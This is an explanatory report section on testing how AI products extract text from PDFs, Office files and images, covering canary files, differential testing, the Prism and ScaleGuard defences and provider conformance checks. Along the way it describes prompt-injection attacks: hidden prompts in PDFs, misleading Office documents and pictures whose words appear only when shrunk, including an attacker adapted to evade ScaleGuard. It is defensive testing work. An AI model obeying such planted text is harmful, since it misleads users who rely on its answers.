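The most direct test is to save exactly what the software passes to the model and compare it with the original. For text, this is the sequence of token numbers, and for a picture, it is the resized pixels. The developer who traced Kimi K2's failed tool calls wrote on the vLLM blog that the token numbers are the "ultimate ground truth", because the text can change at any earlier step. Cakiroglu and colleagues compared resized pixels exactly, which let them test a resizer without running a model.

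This method can reveal any kind of change, but only if someone notices it. A missing footer leaves no visible gap in the extracted text, so a person has to compare the text with the displayed page. Closed products rarely allow this. Some list the steps they take, but the list may be incomplete. In one test of Kimi's web chat, Liu and Ming received an answer inconsistent with the extractor named in the displayed steps.

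### A canary in a footer

Canary files make the check faster because a program can search the output for a known string. When Li tested Office extractors this way, a separate dump of each file's raw text showed that every canary was present, so if one was missing from an extractor's output, the extractor had dropped or altered it.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant reads the footers of Word documents. A tester writes a one-page form with "The stock code is HERON-5821" in the body and "The archive code is OSPREY-3364" in the footer. The test has four steps:

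1. Open the form in Word and check that both codes are visible.
2. Run the assistant's extractor on the form and search the output for both codes. Both should be there.
3. Upload the form in a new conversation and ask for the archive code. The answer should be OSPREY-3364. Do this ten times.
4. Repeat step 3 with a control form that has the archive code in the body instead of the footer.

The tester asks for the code because a summary could reasonably leave out a footer. The results of steps 2 and 3 help locate a fault.

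| Archive code in the extracted text | Archive code in the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The footer reaches the model |
| No | No | The extractor dropped the footer |
| Yes | No | The model overlooked the code, or other software removed it after extraction |
| No | Yes | The model also had a page image or opened the file with a tool |

Outsiders can't do step 2, so they have to rely on the control form. If the assistant gives the code in all ten control runs but never when the code is in the footer, the model can answer the question and the software almost certainly lost the footer. If it fails with both forms, the extractor may have returned nothing, or the model may be at fault. Pasting the sentence straight into the chat would distinguish these cases because it bypasses the product's file handling, as Li's controlled experiment did.

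Mixed results, like those from Claude's chat assistant with the pump manual's footer, are harder to interpret because the product may not have opened the file the same way each time.

A canary tests only one location in one file. The form would pass even if the extractor put text boxes in the wrong order or ignored number formats. Detecting those faults requires separate test files, such as a spreadsheet with a cell that should read $1,000.

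### Comparing several programs

*Differential testing* feeds the same input to several programs and compares their outputs. Testers don't need to know the right output in advance, so the method is useful for finding unknown faults. Liu and Ming used it to find their 25 PDF extraction gaps.

Comparing programs' outputs doesn't show which program is right, and it misses any error that all the programs share. Without Apache Tika, Li's seven spreadsheet extractors would have agreed on the wrong budget total. Comparing extracted text with the displayed page avoids this problem but takes more work. Liu and Ming used OCR for a first comparison and then inspected every page image themselves.

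Differences in output can also reveal which program a product uses. Liu and Ming combined four canary pages that test character tables, column order and two kinds of incomplete font. Each of the 16 programs and processing chains in their study returned a different combination of strings.

They then tried to identify seven PDF loaders in LangChain, a framework for building applications with language models. They report that two documents were enough to tell all seven apart. However, the outputs they print for the PyPDFium2 and PDFMiner loaders are identical for both documents, so they must have distinguished those two by details that the printed outputs leave out.

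Identification is less certain in a commercial product, where other software may clean up the text or divide it into passages. Liu and Ming therefore treat a match as evidence of a type of extractor, not of an exact program and version. Knowing the type still helps a company decide which faults to test for.

### Changes that should not matter

Testers can also make a harmless change to the input and check whether the answer stays the same, a method called *metamorphic testing*. For example, blank pages at the start of a report shouldn't change its conclusions. Using filler pages, Liu and Ming found that Gemini's web chat processed long PDFs differently from short ones. This method doesn't require a known right answer either, but it misses errors that never vary, so an assistant that always misreports the budget as 1,000,000 would pass.

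Zhao and colleagues studied pictures with words that become readable when the picture shrinks, and built a similar check into a defence called ScaleGuard. It compares the text a model reads in the full-size picture with the text it reads in nine smaller copies, made in three sizes with three resizing methods. ScaleGuard rejects the picture if the model consistently reads text in the smaller copies that it didn't read at full size.

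| Attacker | Attack pictures | Success without ScaleGuard | Success with ScaleGuard | Clean pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted to ScaleGuard | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% | 0 of 70 |
| Adapted to ScaleGuard | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 0 of 40 |

Generic changes such as blurring had barely helped the attack. The researchers then adapted it by retraining their picture generator once on examples that had escaped ScaleGuard, and the share of attack pictures ScaleGuard rejected fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. Further rounds might lower that share more.

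The success rates also depend on how strictly a judge model decides whether a description contains the hidden words. With a stricter judge, ScaleGuard cut the success rate from 15.7% to 5.7% for the original attack and from 17.5% to 7.5% for the adapted one. The second drop, from seven successes to three, could be due to chance.

ScaleGuard raised no false alarms in 70 pictures, which is encouraging, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%, or 40 of every 1,000 harmless pictures. It also needs ten readings of each picture, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long these take. Because ScaleGuard is designed to detect text that appears when a picture shrinks, it probably wouldn't detect the loss of small print or other detail.

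### Whole vocabularies and single components

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, so testers can try every entry, whereas nobody can try every possible file. Running the GlitchPatch study's repetition, spelling and counting tests on all 248,320 entries in Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary takes about 745,000 prompts. This finds entries that fail on their own but misses faults that depend on a sequence of tokens, such as the one that made Claude Opus 5 continue the user's text after a short message of ordinary words.

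Developers can measure the effect of one component by replacing it and keeping everything else the same. *CroissantMiner* (2026) tested PDF extractors this way. Its system reads papers about datasets and fills in 30 standard fields, such as the licence and the publication date. The test gave two models 30 papers and changed only the software that extracted the text. The table shows the models' scores with each extractor, on a scale from 0 to 1.

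| Extractor | Sonnet 4.6, ten basic fields | Sonnet 4.6, all fields | GPT-5.4, ten basic fields | GPT-5.4, all fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPDF2 | 0.770 | 0.573 | 0.670 | 0.532 |
| PyMuPDF | 0.748 | 0.566 | 0.670 | 0.541 |
| Docling, full export | 0.749 | 0.564 | 0.656 | 0.539 |
| Docling, default export | 0.670 | 0.542 | 0.548 | 0.521 |

The choice of extractor hardly mattered for this task, but one of Docling's settings did. Its default export leaves out page headers and footers, where papers usually print the venue and year. Scores on the basic fields were 0.08 lower for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.11 lower for GPT-5.4 than with the full export, mostly because of errors in the publication date and citation. The average score across all fields fell by only about 0.02, so a team that tracked only that average could easily miss the problem.

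One technical report from 2009 used an old type of font. Docling's default engine replaced its letters with the wrong ones, and Sonnet 4.6 refused to process the result. Anyone who saw only the refusal would probably have blamed the model. Docling's alternative engine read the same file correctly.

Developers can also test a component by bypassing it. To find the fault in Kimi K2's prompts, the vLLM developer applied the chat template outside vLLM and sent the finished string to a lower-level interface. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that the problem was in how vLLM used the template.

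These experiments require access to the system's parts, and the results may not carry over to other tasks. An extractor that works well for publication dates may still attach prices to the wrong items in a table.

### Scanning PDFs

Companies also need to check the files that users upload. Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that searches a PDF's internal structure for features that can make the extracted text differ from the page, such as replacement text, hidden layers and fonts without a character table. On 4,722 academic papers, the scanner took less than 0.3 seconds per file on average, while rendering the pages and reading them with OCR took more than 20 seconds per file.

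The researchers also ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web. The table shows the share of files in which the scanner found each kind of feature. A strong finding means the feature directly changes the extracted text or closely matches a known gap, not that the file is malicious.

| Kind of feature | Academic papers, any finding | Academic papers, strong finding | Web files, any finding | Web files, strong finding |
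|---|---|---|---|---|
| Font decoding | 6.81% | 6.81% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Reading order | 3.08% | 0.00% | 1.53% | 0.00% |
| Hidden text | 0.11% | 0.04% | 0.48% | 0.28% |
| Replaced meaning | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.46% | 0.46% |

If a journal blocked every paper in which the scanner reported a strong finding, it would reject about one in 15 papers because of their fonts. Liu and Ming inspected a random 30 of these papers, and all were harmless. Most came from LaTeX or related software. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose which files to check more closely, not to block files automatically.

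The scanner detects all 25 gaps in Liu and Ming's own test files, but they wrote its rules for those gaps. When they tried it on seven files from another group's toolkit for hiding prompts in PDFs, it flagged five. The other two used metadata and invisible characters, which the scanner doesn't cover.

### Rebuilding what Office displays

Prism, Li's defence for Office files, tries to give the model the text a person would see. Its main program follows the format's specification. It removes hidden text, includes footers that belong to the page and applies number formats, so the budget total becomes 1,000 instead of 1,000,000.

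The specification leaves some things undefined, such as the reading order of text boxes on a slide. In these cases, Prism renders the document with two different programs and has a vision-language model read both images. If the readings agree, Prism uses their order; otherwise, it marks that part of the document as ambiguous. The readings can agree and still be wrong, because both programs could make the same mistake.

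Li tested the main program on the 28 extra documents from the controlled experiment. All 84 of the three models' answers had been misled when they used text from markitdown, but none were with text from Prism. In a separate test of reading order, the rendering step recovered the right sequence in all 14 slide layouts that had only one sensible order, including eight built as attacks.

The main program takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 for markitdown. Rendering takes about 12 seconds, and Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations need it. At those rates, processing would average about half a second for a spreadsheet, 2.5 seconds for a Word document and 12 seconds for a presentation. A company that mostly handles spreadsheets could use Prism with little delay, but one with many presentations would lose most of the speed advantage.

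Prism can also check an existing extractor's output instead of replacing the extractor. In this mode, it flagged five of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%. Several of the five contained real differences, such as text outside the visible slide, so not every warning was a mistake. But to avoid flagging ordinary layouts, the checker accepts changes in the order of whole lines, and it could miss a reversed contract clause if each text box forms its own line. The drop from 84 misled answers to none came from using Prism as a replacement, so it doesn't show how well the checker detects attacks.

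Prism's main program doesn't yet handle chart text in spreadsheets or the contents of presentations, and it missed extremely small text. Removing hidden content can also be unhelpful, for example if a user asks what is on a hidden sheet.

Li designed both Prism and the 28 documents that test it, which cover only the four kinds of attack that the main program was built to handle. The researchers behind ScaleGuard and the PDF scanner also built the attacks that these defences address. All these researchers understand the faults well, but they are likely to test for those they already know. The 210 misleading documents from the separate study by Liu and colleagues would be a harder test for Prism. Of the three defences, only ScaleGuard faced an attacker who had adapted to it.

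### Comparing providers of the same model

Many companies host the same open-weight models, but services that offer a model under the same name can differ. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that providers may alter prompts, change default settings or use a compressed version of the model. Conformance tests compare each service with a reference, usually the model maker's own service.

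Moonshot developed such a test for Kimi K2. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends Moonshot's prompts to another provider and compares the resulting tool calls with those from the official service. The test exposed the template faults on vLLM. After the fixes, 3,997 of the 4,000 requests (99.925%) finished successfully, but 24% of the tool calls still failed validation. The published counts for the first, faulty run add up to the same number of finished requests, so a company that monitored only whether requests finished would have seen no difference between the two runs.

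Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of six checks that Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6. Providers must first show that their service enforces the required settings, because incorrect settings had caused many of the odd scores users reported. A five-minute text recognition test checks for basic faults in image handling, and a larger test uses varied pictures to check how the service prepares them. The remaining checks cover long answers, tool calls and programming. None of the six checks covers the conversion of PDF or Office files.

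The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. This is practical for a hosting company, but probably not for a customer who wants to check a provider every week.

Moonshot also sells access to the service that it uses as the reference. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* cites an independent evaluation by Andon Labs as evidence that the official service is better at tool calling. Even with an unbiased reference, a conformance test measures agreement with the reference, not correctness, so if the official service had a fault, a provider that fixed it would score worse.

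Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, developed a cheaper test that needs 600 very short answers from each service. They sent 12 prompts repeatedly and compared the frequency of each answer with its probability from DeepSeek's official service. Answers from all six outside providers differed from those probabilities, while answers from a second check of the official service did not. The test can't show which component caused a difference, and it doesn't cover image handling. A difference also doesn't mean that a service is worse, since the test scores had little detectable relation to accuracy on a set of difficult science questions.

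*DiFR* (2025) found similar variation among five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. It warns that a high score may come from a different tokenizer or chat template rather than a degraded model. Template differences can do serious damage, as Kimi K2's missing assistant turn shows, although *DiFR* calls such differences benign. A high score is therefore a reason to check the tokenizer and chat template.

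A dishonest provider could also recognise a fixed set of test prompts and send only those to a faithful copy of the model. Wu and colleagues point out that keeping the prompts secret only delays this, because the provider sees each one when it arrives. Tests that resemble ordinary requests are harder to recognise.

### Testing again after updates

Test results can become outdated when a component changes. Li notes that companies can change how they process files without announcing it, and three of the PDF gaps that worked with GPT-5.4 no longer worked with GPT-5.5. *Regression testing* means repeating the same tests after each update to check whether anything that used to work has broken.

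A team that runs its own extractor can keep a set of canary files with the expected text for each. Checking the extracted text doesn't require a model, and at markitdown's speed, 1,000 files would take about a minute. The expected text should come from the page as people see it. If the team saves the old extractor's output instead, the test will treat existing errors as correct and report fixes as faults. The set should also include long files, because a product may process them differently from short ones.

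Good records make a failed test easier to explain. *CroissantMiner* stores the model version, the PDF extractor version and a code identifying the exact prompt with every result. If publication dates went missing, its developers could check which of the three had changed.

Customers of a closed product usually don't know when its software changes, so they have to repeat their tests on a schedule. Uploading 20 files ten times each would take 200 uploads per round, so a company could test a smaller set of files each week and the full set when a new model appears.

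Moonshot gives hosting companies early access to new models so that they can run its checks before customers use the models, and it plans to publish the results on a leaderboard. Each score will apply only to the software the hosting company was running at the time, so a company that updates vLLM or a chat template would need to run the checks again.
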